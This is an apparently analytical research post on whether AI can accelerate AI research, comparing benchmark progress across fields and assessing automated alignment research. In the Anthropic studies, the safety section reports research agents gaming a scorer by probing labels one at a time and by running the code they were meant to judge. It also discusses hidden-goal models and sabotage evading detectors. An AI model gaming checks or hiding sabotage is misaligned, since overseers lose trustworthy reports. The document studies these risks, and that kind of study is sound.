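With a hundred times the labour, output doubles in the first row and rises thirtyfold in the last. With only twice the labour, output would rise by a factor of 1.33 in the first row and 1.46 in the last. Evidence from ordinary changes in staff and computing power can therefore fit very different forecasts of the effect of abundant AI labour.

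In 2025, Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. One obstacle is that nobody knows whether larger models require larger experiments. Lourie and colleagues' scaling work suggests that small experiments can stay informative with enough tuning. If they do, researchers can run more of them as processors improve. If experiments have to grow with the models, the same processors will support fewer of them.

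Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easy way to learn more, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Suppose they answered that either one alone would give 1.2 times the progress and both together would give 2 times. If the elasticity were 1, doubling both would give only 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 times the progress, so an answer of 2 would suggest that researchers and computing power are complements.

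In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) are more confident that research can overcome such limits. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead within six years to a singularity, in which growth becomes infinite in finite time. Bottlenecks don't change this result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough, because the ceiling in the speedup formula rises from 5 to 100 as the share of work that AI speeds up rises from 80% to 99%. Higher output also funds more research.

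The condition that automation keeps advancing fast enough is doubtful. Models have improved quickly at work that a program can score, but the open-ended case studies give little reason to expect the same pace for choosing questions or judging evidence. Computing power is a different kind of limit because better software can use processors more efficiently but cannot supply more of them. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI expects that computing power could become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks ease.

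### When progress would sustain its own acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues ask under what conditions AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or computing power. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. Whether this loop sustains an acceleration depends on the product of three quantities:

$$\underbrace{r}_{\text{return to research}} \times \underbrace{\varepsilon}_{\text{research gain per point}} \times \underbrace{6.5}_{\text{points per unit of efficiency}} > 1$$

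The return to research, r, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency doubles when a model needs half as much training compute to reach the same ability. Both efficiency and the main research inputs have roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1.

The other two quantities use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from dozens of benchmarks into one number. According to Epoch AI's data, the index rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). Cunningham and colleagues assume that an equal gain in efficiency has the same effect. The condition then requires ε to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each additional ECI point must raise research productivity by more than about 15%, since gaining the next point takes about that much more research.

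They then estimate how much each point has raised productivity so far. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 along with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive, which works out to a gain of about 9% per point. The feedback loop therefore seems too weak to sustain an acceleration, even with a fourfold gain that Cunningham and colleagues think is probably exaggerated. If staff were only twice as productive, the gain would be about 4% per point.

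This conclusion could easily change, because every number in the calculation is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold each year. If research effort still only triples, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. Similarly, if the whole fourfold gain came during the last 8 of the 16 points, each of those points was worth about 19%, which is above even the original threshold. In a note for METR (2026), two of these researchers call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

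The threshold applies only to an acceleration that would continue without more staff or processors. Below the threshold, AI can still make progress faster this year than last while companies also hire people and buy processors.

Cunningham and colleagues also show how an acceleration could begin and then fade, which is a particular risk if AI helps mainly with work that is easy to check. Suppose two parts of model training each use half of the computing power, and AI improves only one. However efficient that part becomes, total efficiency can at most double. Some parts also have a natural limit. A kernel that already runs at 50% of a processor's maximum efficiency can become only twice as efficient. Training on scored tasks could therefore produce a spurt of progress that ends once the remaining gains depend on architecture or data, where ideas take more resources to test.

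### What has happened to the pace

Epoch AI examined four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, including the ECI and METR's time horizon. The acceleration seems to come from reasoning models, which developers train largely with verifiable rewards. This suggests that training on checkable tasks has already sped up AI progress directly, by producing better models. The evidence doesn't show that those models then sped up research. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch AI dates the faster trend to early 2024, a year before Claude Code came out.

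Epoch AI estimates that the ECI has grown by 14 points a year since late 2024. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is 17% faster, a small increase compared with the much larger rise in agent use at OpenAI over the same period. Differences between the two indexes could account for some of it.

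OpenAI has also published its models' log-perplexity, or loss on text they did not train on. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 was barely better than GPT-4 on this measure, but later models have improved quickly. OpenAI attributes the faster gains of 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Log-perplexity is a weak basis for comparing companies because it reflects only the first stage of training and can vary with how a model divides text into tokens.

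The strongest evidence of a recent acceleration comes from Anthropic, though in September 2026 the company still found no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI. In its November review, METR estimated that Anthropic's own version of the ECI has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI but calls that share very uncertain.

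The two findings are closer than they seem. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made it about 1.7 times as fast, which is less than double. Under the models above, this is also consistent with the much larger gains that Anthropic's staff report. If AI had made research labour 12 times as productive, labour had a weight of one half and the elasticity were 0.5, total output would be only 1.8 times as high. But many other combinations of values would give a similar result.

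Naam is sceptical about how much of the acceleration came from AI. He argues that much of Anthropic's faster progress came from catching up with the leading companies. He also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of it. This doesn't directly contradict METR, because a company can spend more on experiments or data without scaling up its training runs any faster. According to Infobae, METR warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

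Naam also questions whether a higher index means better research. On METR's benchmark, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time doubles with about every five ECI points. The tasks predicted from this relationship are 33 times as long as those he estimates agents complete that reliably inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those at Google. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 25 ECI points, which is nearly two years of progress at 14 points a year. He finds the gap at OpenAI grew between June and October. If he is right, a rise in the index overstates the gain in useful work, and the feedback loop in Cunningham and colleagues' model may be weaker than its benchmark scores imply.

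However, Naam's task length of 16 minutes depends heavily on the 80% standard. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, so a 50% standard would give a task length of roughly two hours. The lower standard may suit work with a reliable check, while the 80% standard is closer to what people need for work they have to inspect by hand.

### How late the evidence arrives

Others reply that public measures lag behind what is happening inside the companies, because researchers have to turn a faster method into a better model, then test and release it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), concedes that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump followed by the old rate of progress. He argues that the company's unreleased models, three of which finished training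 between July and October, rule this out. Including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times, the figure in the technical report for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model, to 1.9 times.

Averaging over a long period adds to the delay. Suppose an index rises at 14 points a year for almost a year and then at 28 points a year for the last two and a half months. The average over those 14 months is about 16.4 points a year, the same as OpenAI's figure. That figure therefore fits a recent doubling as well as a small, steady improvement, and only data from shorter periods could distinguish the two.

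If models that companies trained in the autumn of 2026 reflect a much faster pace, though, the public index should rise clearly faster than 14 points a year once they are released. If it stays on its old trend through 2027, the lag between training and release will no longer be a good explanation.

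## Comparison with mathematics, cybersecurity and other checkable fields

Training on scored tasks could help AI research more than other fields in three senses. AI research could be the field where AI performs best relative to human experts, where it is improving fastest, or where a given improvement has the largest consequences. A different field could rank first in each sense. Calculators are far better than people at arithmetic but stopped improving at it long ago, and a field in which AI improves slowly can still matter most if many other fields depend on it.

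### Level against human experts

Mathematics has the highest scores. FrontierMath is a set of original problems by expert mathematicians, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. Epoch AI explains in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* that a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. A model submits a short program that must return its answer within 30 seconds. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 in September 2026, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). That matches 40 of the 41 problems Epoch AI keeps private. Astra also solved the only problem that no AI had solved before.

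A correct final answer doesn't always mean the mathematics behind it is correct. When Tier 4 came out, models had solved three of its problems, but with unjustified assumptions. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own.

The problems also all have known answers. Each author did a few weeks of research and turned the result into a question that a program can check. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tested models on 68 problems that were still open in August 2026. With a budget of $300 per problem, a model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. Astra solved two (3%), and the other four models solved none.

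The same drop appears in the nanoGPT speedrun, where agents gain only about 1% when they start from the human record. In both fields, how well agents perform depends greatly on whether someone has already found the answer.

OpenAI's own results on open problems look better. In October 2026 the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with Lean versions of many of the proofs. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took, on average, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from about 4,000 problems. If each family answers one of those problems, the success rate is about 9%.

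That rate isn't comparable with Astra's 3%, because the model and the problems were different and OpenAI chose what to publish. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that announced solutions are usually "a numerator without a denominator", since failures go unreported. OpenAI's figure of 4,000 supplies a denominator, but the numerator is still uncertain. Only about 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Lean also can't show that a result is new or important, or that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim.

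In cybersecurity, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step exercise in 6 of 10 attempts and a second exercise, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. The networks were small and undefended, and the model began with access to them, so the results don't show how it would perform against a defended network. On AISI's separate set of narrow tasks, the model solved the six longest on every attempt. AISI estimates that each of these would take an expert at least eight hours.

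Results in general software are more mixed. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, a model has to rebuild a complete program without seeing its source code, and hidden tests compare the two programs' outputs. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours, for $251. The researchers estimate that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. But Opus 4.7 solved only 56% of the tasks, and no model rebuilt any of the largest programs. The original programs are public, so the models may have memorized some of the code.

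Compared with human experts, agents have stronger results in mathematics with known answers and narrow security tasks than in AI research engineering. In AI research engineering, agents beat experts when both have little time, but experts have overtaken them when given more time, and agents did even worse on open-ended projects. None of these benchmarks gave experts in different fields equally hard problems, so the comparison can't show how large the difference between fields is.

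### Rate of improvement

The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was about 5% in July 2025 and rose by more than 90 percentage points in 14 months. In between, GPT-5 Pro reached 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*) and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). Later, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0% and Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2%.

The test changed during this period. In November 2025 Epoch AI let models use ten times as much text per problem, according to the change log in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. In June 2026 it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. If correct answers to all 19 had been marked wrong, no model could have scored above 62% on the old set. Part of the jump from 38% to 83.0% may therefore come from these corrections and removals.

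OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4. The published Tier 4 results give no sign that this access helped. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI hadn't seen, and five of the eight problems that GPT-5 Pro solved at least once were among those 20. On the easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, solving 52% of them and 42% of the rest. All of these differences could be due to chance.

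To compare this rise with progress in other fields, one needs a common scale. METR's time horizon provides one. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, relate a model's chance p of completing a task to the time t that the task takes a person:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)$$

Here h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Doubling h multiplies the odds of success on every task by e^β. On METR's own tasks, β averages about 0.6, so each doubling multiplies the odds by about 1.8.

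As the score on Tier 4 rose from 5% to 97.6%, the odds of success rose about 760-fold. This would take 11 doublings, or one every 1.3 months, if β is 0.6, but only 3.3 doublings, or one every 4.2 months, if β is 2. The calculation treats all the problems as equally long, and nobody has published a value of β for FrontierMath. The rise in the score therefore doesn't show whether ability in mathematics grew exceptionally fast or at about the same pace as in software.

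METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the same method to nine benchmarks. Competition mathematics, science questions, competitive programming and METR's software tasks all had horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes or more, which were doubling every two to six months. The horizon for one mathematics contest was doubling about every three months. METR calls each estimate noisy, because many benchmarks lack measurements of how long people take.

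In computer use, which means working through web pages and desktop programs as a person would, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software and reasoning but grew at a similar rate. Programs can check this work too, so automatic checks alone don't guarantee long horizons. METR mentions clumsy tools as one possible cause of the gap, since inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures that one benchmark's designers examined. These figures are from early 2025 and no longer describe current models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a later computer-use benchmark.

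In software, Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025. METR (2026) later put the figure at 196 days. SWE-bench Verified scores implied a much faster doubling, about every 70 days from late 2023 through 2024. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's estimates of task time explain part of the difference. Those estimates are for an engineer who knows the project well, while METR mostly times skilled people who are new to the code. In a separate experiment on METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. If the estimates are too short mainly for easy issues, they exaggerate the increase in task length as models progress from easy issues to hard ones. Audits have also found many faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified.

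AISI measures AI models' time horizon on cybersecurity tasks at an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, and two later models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did better than either trend predicted. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months for software from METR's data, over a similar period and at the same success rate. The difference between 4.7 and 4.2 months is too small to matter, because leaving out any single model moves AISI's own figure to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

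There is no such trend for AI research engineering alone. METR's original set of 170 tasks includes the seven from RE-Bench, but METR rates them all at eight hours, so they can't show how success changes with task length. The available scores use other measures, such as the share of Kaggle competitions in which an agent wins a medal.

### A field that is harder to check

Self-driving improved more slowly than any other field in METR's study. The horizon of Tesla's system doubled about every 20 months, compared with every two to six months for the software and reasoning benchmarks. Driving is a poor fit for Karpathy's conditions for practice because nobody can reset a real road to the moment before a mistake, and serious mistakes are rare enough that a short drive provides little evidence about safety.

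This fits the idea that checks determine the rate of progress, but only weakly supports it. A driving system also has to react immediately using the car's computer, and METR had to measure it differently, by how long it drives between failures. Either difference could matter more than the difficulty of checking.

Office work with no automatic score would be a better control. METR notes that its benchmarks mostly leave out the main skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. It also says that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to improve on through reinforcement learning. Progress may be slower in work without automatic scoring, which these benchmarks can't measure.

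Kwa and colleagues came closer to testing this on their own tasks. They rated the longer ones on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the task was new or the environment kept changing. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy ones. This counts against a simple link between tidy feedback and fast progress. However, all of these tasks were scored automatically, so the result doesn't cover work that lacks an automatic check.

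The table brings the main figures together.

| Field | Level | Rate | Why the figures are not strictly comparable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 97.6% on Tier 4; 3% on open Erdős problems | Tier 4 from about 5% to 97.6% in 14 months | Epoch AI corrected the problems and raised the text limit |
| Cybersecurity | Completed two simulated networks, in 6 and 3 of 10 attempts | 80% horizon doubled every 4.7 months | Undefended networks; AISI caps the text a model may use on the narrow tasks |
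| General software | 56% on MirrorCode | 80% horizon doubled every 4.2 months | Public programs; METR's set includes some AI research |
| AI research engineering | Ahead of experts on short budgets; about 1% past the speedrun record | Kaggle medals from 16.9% to 61.3% in under two years | Different scaffolds; no time-horizon trend of its own |
| Computer use | Horizon 40 to 100 times shorter than in software (2025) | Similar to software | Old data from few benchmarks |
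| Self-driving | No comparison with expert drivers | Horizon doubled every 20 months | Measured by time between failures |

Scores have risen fastest in mathematics and at about the same rate as each other in cybersecurity and software, while AI research engineering can't be ranked. The figures also don't show how much each field gained from a given amount of training, because companies don't publish how they divide training between fields. That division may matter a good deal. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's Astra has the highest score on Epoch AI's mathematics index, at 170, but trails Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on the software index by 164 to 167. One would expect the same model to lead both if only the nature of each field mattered.

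### What developers gain from training on their own research

An AI company has unusually good access to AI research tasks. It can turn its records of past experiments, including the code, settings and results, into exercises with known outcomes. It also has the processors and employs the people who ran those experiments, who can say when a check is wrong. To train a model on hospital work, the same company would have to obtain records and doctors' time from outside.

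Writing new problems can be slow even in a field with excellent checks. A Tier 4 problem took a professor or postdoctoral researcher weeks to write, and Epoch AI still had to correct or remove 19 of the 50. But in mathematics, open problems can also serve as tasks, because a proof checker needs only a precise statement of the problem, not a known answer. Adamczewski and Bloom chose their 68 problems from a public list of 652 open ones.

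The company also benefits directly. If a model speeds up a kernel, the company's own training runs cost less, even if no customer buys anything. A new theorem may bring prestige and show what a model can do, but it rarely lowers the developer's costs. Companies therefore have a strong reason to train on AI research even if each task is expensive. This incentive doesn't prove that they do so, however, and OpenAI evidently valued mathematics enough to pay for FrontierMath.

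Checking results takes more computing time in AI research than in mathematics or cybersecurity. Security exercises often hide a short text, called a flag, inside a system. An agent that returns the flag has almost certainly got in, and comparing two strings takes almost no time. In the speedrun, it takes roughly 356 processor-hours to have only a 50% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.0005 in loss. A machine could run about 43,000 FrontierMath answers in that time, even if each used its full 30 seconds, and it wouldn't need expensive graphics processors. A proof checker also returns the same result every time it checks a given proof.

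Cheap checks matter less when the attempts are expensive. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding the ten solutions cost roughly $2,000 in model use, or about $200 each, not counting other major problems that the company tried without success. At that price, nearly all the cost of training on such problems would come from the attempts. Mathematics has the greatest advantage on shorter problems, where a model can make many attempts cheaply.

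AI research tasks also vary in how much time and compute they take to check. Timing a kernel takes seconds, which makes it much closer to checking a mathematics problem than to testing a change meant for large models. If a company trains models mainly on the tasks that are easiest to check, checking takes little more time and compute than it does in mathematics, but the training covers less of what researchers do.

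### The consequences of an improvement

The best argument for putting AI research first is that a model that gets better at it helps to build its successor, which may then be better at mathematics, security and software as well. Training on mathematics has a narrower benefit, which is that the model proves more theorems. AI research could therefore matter most even if each hour of training improves a model less at AI research than at mathematics.

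Suppose that training makes the automatically scored half of AI research 10% faster and leaves the other half unchanged. By Amdahl's law, research as a whole would be 4.8% faster. If the Epoch Capabilities Index normally rises by 14 points a year, and progress keeps pace with research, it would rise by about 0.7 points more. That gain is small in any one field, but across ten equally important fields it would total about 7 points, so training directly on one field would have to raise it by 7 points to do as much good. The gain would also recur each year as long as research stayed faster, whereas a single round of mathematics training would raise mathematics performance only once.

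This argument assumes that progress on the scored parts of AI research produces models that are better across other fields. Even a single gain would spread, so the argument doesn't require a feedback loop strong enough to sustain its own acceleration. The assumption could fail if progress stays inside the scored work, so that kernels and small models improve but the choice of what to build doesn't. METR expects how quickly AI research is automated to depend on the last skills that AI learns, which may well be the ones that no program can score.

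The gains might also reach only some fields. Faster kernels speed up every kind of training, including training on mathematics and software tasks, but they don't provide a way to score work in management or nursing. Fields held back by the lack of a good check will benefit less, unless better models can also judge the work.

Improvements in cybersecurity can have consequences without any such premise, because a security flaw that a model finds today can be fixed or exploited today. AISI says that defenders already report significant advances in finding flaws with recent models, and that organisations will have to deal with new risks within months. Cybersecurity therefore has a good claim to priority over the next year, while the case for AI research gets stronger over a longer period if the premise holds.

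Companies could test the premise with improvements their agents have already found. They could train two otherwise identical models on the same number of processor-hours, one with the improvements and one without, and compare them on mathematics, on software and on work that only human experts can judge.

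## Safety research: how much of it can be scored

Some AI research is meant to make systems safer rather than more capable. Much of it is alignment research, the work on making models behave as people intend. Safety research uses the same code, processors and training methods as other AI research, so better engineering agents should help with it too. How much they help depends on how much of the work a program can score.

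In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they ask whether a measure such as loss has improved. In "normal science", they ask whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, and they can settle many disagreements with further experiments or mathematics. In conceptual research, they can only think and argue. Physicists could test relativity, so it isn't conceptual in this sense.

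Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment research is normal science, which he calls empirical alignment research. The table extends his scheme to five tasks.

| Task | Kind of research | How people can check the result |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the rate of a known bad behaviour | Number-go-up | Count how often it happens before and after training |
| Improve a detector of sabotage | Number-go-up, on planted cases | Count the cases it catches and its false alarms |
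| Find out why a model deceives people | Normal science | Change the suspected cause and see if the behaviour changes |
| Judge whether a safety test predicts behaviour in real use | Partly conceptual | Compare it with real use, but only after release |
| Decide whether an argument that a model is safe is sound | Conceptual | Expert argument |

Work on the detector can only partly be scored. If a new version catches 90 of 100 planted cases, up from 80, with no more false alarms, it has clearly improved on those cases. But that result doesn't show whether a model that wanted to hide sabotage would behave like the planted cases.

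### Ten known failures

Lowering the rate of a known bad behaviour is the easiest safety task to automate. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduced sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong), political bias and one kind of jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training).

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, ran a larger test covering ten failures, including deception, reward hacking and privacy violations. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They shared a literature survey and could read each other's results. Each agent proposed a method, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and received a score. The agents couldn't use test data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model,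 and another copy of Claude read their code before it ran.

Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, the score is the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that a method closes:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which favours even progress. A method that closes 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43. A method that closes 0.5 of the gap on each benchmark does better, with a geometric mean of 0.5. If performance on even one benchmark doesn't improve, the score is zero.

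Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that damaged general knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following, but only when the trained model's 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the original model's. A method could therefore pass despite a small loss in one of these abilities, or any loss in an ability they didn't test.

The agents reduced all ten failures. Anthropic, which ran the programme behind the study, reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. The top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in nearly all tests with Petri, a tool that tries to provoke bad behaviour in simulated conversations. The improvement didn't generalise when the agents optimised only one benchmark instead of several measures.

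### The comparison with 28 researchers

The human baseline came from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures, and Chen and colleagues implemented and tested the ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it.

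Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't see their results and try again. The scoring made that a serious handicap. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability tests and scored above zero. Fixing the result on a single difficult benchmark might have changed that.

The agents also had many more attempts, with about 150 scored methods per failure against roughly four human ideas. If human and agent ideas were equally good, with each score drawn independently from the same distribution, the agents would have the best idea for a given failure about 97% of the time, and for all seven failures about 82% of the time. Their wins on all seven are therefore poor evidence that they have better ideas, though good evidence that they can test many ideas cheaply, at about $4 an hour in model use compared with the researchers'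 pay of $150 an hour.

Anthropic's summary makes the difference look larger than it was. It compares the agents' 85% on deception with 20% for human researchers, but the 20% is the average of six proposals. According to the same page, the agents' best method was only 20% ahead of the best human one.

In another test, 30 runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. All 60 runs drew on the same literature, so the test compares ways of choosing a starting point and doesn't show that human ideas are useless. The agents relied heavily on published work. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a variation on a known technique.

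Chen and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to repair an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent optimised a Petri score, and the final result was also measured with Petri, so this is weaker evidence of a general improvement than the Petri results in the main experiment.

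### Supervising a stronger model

An earlier Anthropic experiment turned a harder safety problem into a scored task. People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, studied a small version of this problem, in which a weak model labels examples and a stronger model learns from those imperfect labels. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

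$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with correct labels} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}$$

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would reach 80% with correct labels but reaches 65% with the teacher's, the PGR is 0.25.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods for predicting which of two chat answers people prefer, and scored 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then scored 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. Here too the agents made more attempts. They worked 800 hours in total, about seven times as long as two people working eight hours a day for seven days.

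The results generalised unevenly. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on checking mathematics but only 0.47 on checking code, which was twice the human baseline. The second method scored 0.75 on mathematics and made the student worse on code. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the gain was 0.5 points, which could be noise. Anthropic calls this idea the agents' most effective, but according to the full report, the method tested had a PGR of 0.78, so the test doesn't show how well the method that scored 0.97 would do.

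The agents also found loopholes that the researchers had not predicted. They could submit predictions as often as they liked, so some changed one answer at a time and watched the score to work out the correct label. Others ran the code they were meant to judge, which gave them the answers without the teacher's help. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries.

A more basic limit is that calculating the PGR requires the correct labels. Wen and colleagues had them because their strong model was small and its tasks were ordinary. People supervising an AI system that knows more than they do would not have them, and would need another reason to believe a method still worked.

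### The case that safety keeps pace

These studies suggest that measurable safety work can speed up alongside capability work. Training one of Chen and colleagues' small models took about half a processor-hour, compared with 1.4 processor-hours for a nanoGPT speedrun. Carlsmith also expects that empirical safety experiments will often need less computing power than capability experiments. Both Anthropic studies kept the research agents' weights fixed, but developers could use the same scores as rewards to train such agents. One danger is that this training would also reward a model for finding gaps in safety tests.

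Carlsmith also thinks measurable work can help with work that is hard to measure. Researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reach the right answers. If a method of supervision works in this test, they would have some reason to trust it on questions whose answers nobody knows. Wen and colleagues similarly hope that a good way to learn from weak supervision could help train models on work that is hard to score.

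Jan Leike, a co-author of the weak-to-strong study, writes in *Alignment is not solved* that alignment "increasingly looks solvable". *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) is more cautious, reporting that models have become better aligned on several measures as they have become more capable, but not enough to match the higher stakes.

### The case that the unmeasured part decides

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that faster research could produce a convincing but wrong verdict that a model is safe, even if the research agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. Developers most want to know how a very capable model would behave when it could do serious harm, but they can't safely measure this. They have to infer it from tests in safer settings, then combine many pieces of evidence into one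 estimate of the risk.

Combining the evidence is difficult because studies can share a mistake. Suppose that a model has a 50% chance of pursuing a hidden goal. A safe model always passes a certain kind of test, and an unsafe one passes half the time. If the model passes ten independent tests, the chance that it is unsafe falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose that all ten tests rest on one assumption with a 10% chance of being false, and that an unsafe model would pass every test if the assumption were false. After ten passes, the chance that the model is unsafe is then about 9%. Passing another hundred tests that rest on the same assumption would still leave it at about 9%, however quickly agents ran them.

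Bowkis and colleagues expect such errors to be harder to find in AI-generated research. Training rewards work that looks right to reviewers, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Agents with the same weights may also repeat each other's mistakes. An error in a safety assessment could lead developers to release a dangerous model, whereas a bad result in capability research usually means that a training run fails and they try again.

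In the blog version of their study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen and colleagues write that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The paper's narrower wording, that benchmarks chosen in advance decide this, is more accurate because people still chose the ten failures and judged that the benchmarks represented them. Current agents seem poorly suited to making these choices, since those in Kirgis and colleagues' study tested good ideas on data that couldn't show whether the ideas were right.

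Safety research will gain less from agents than capability research if a smaller share of it can be scored, even if agents speed up all scorable work equally. Suppose a program can score half of capability research but only a quarter of safety research, and agents do the scorable part ten times as fast. Capability research then becomes about 1.8 times as fast and safety research about 1.3 times. Nobody has measured either share. Chen and colleagues give another reason safety research may lag: serious failures may appear only when an agent works for days, and each test of a fix would then take far longer than their 30-minute runs.

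The evidence so far supports the optimistic view for failures that people already know how to measure. For other failures, people mainly disagree about whether experiments can test the assumptions that safety assessments share. Faster empirical work would reduce the 9% in the example if experiments can test those assumptions, but otherwise it would only add more tests of the same kind.

### Evidence that could separate the two views

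Researchers could check whether safety scores predict the next model's problems. Chen and colleagues suggest training a forecaster on past generations of models, using only what developers knew before each new model appeared. Accurate forecasts would mean that measurable work captures much of what matters. Bowkis and colleagues' view would look stronger if models kept improving on existing benchmarks while each generation brought serious failures that no benchmark covered.

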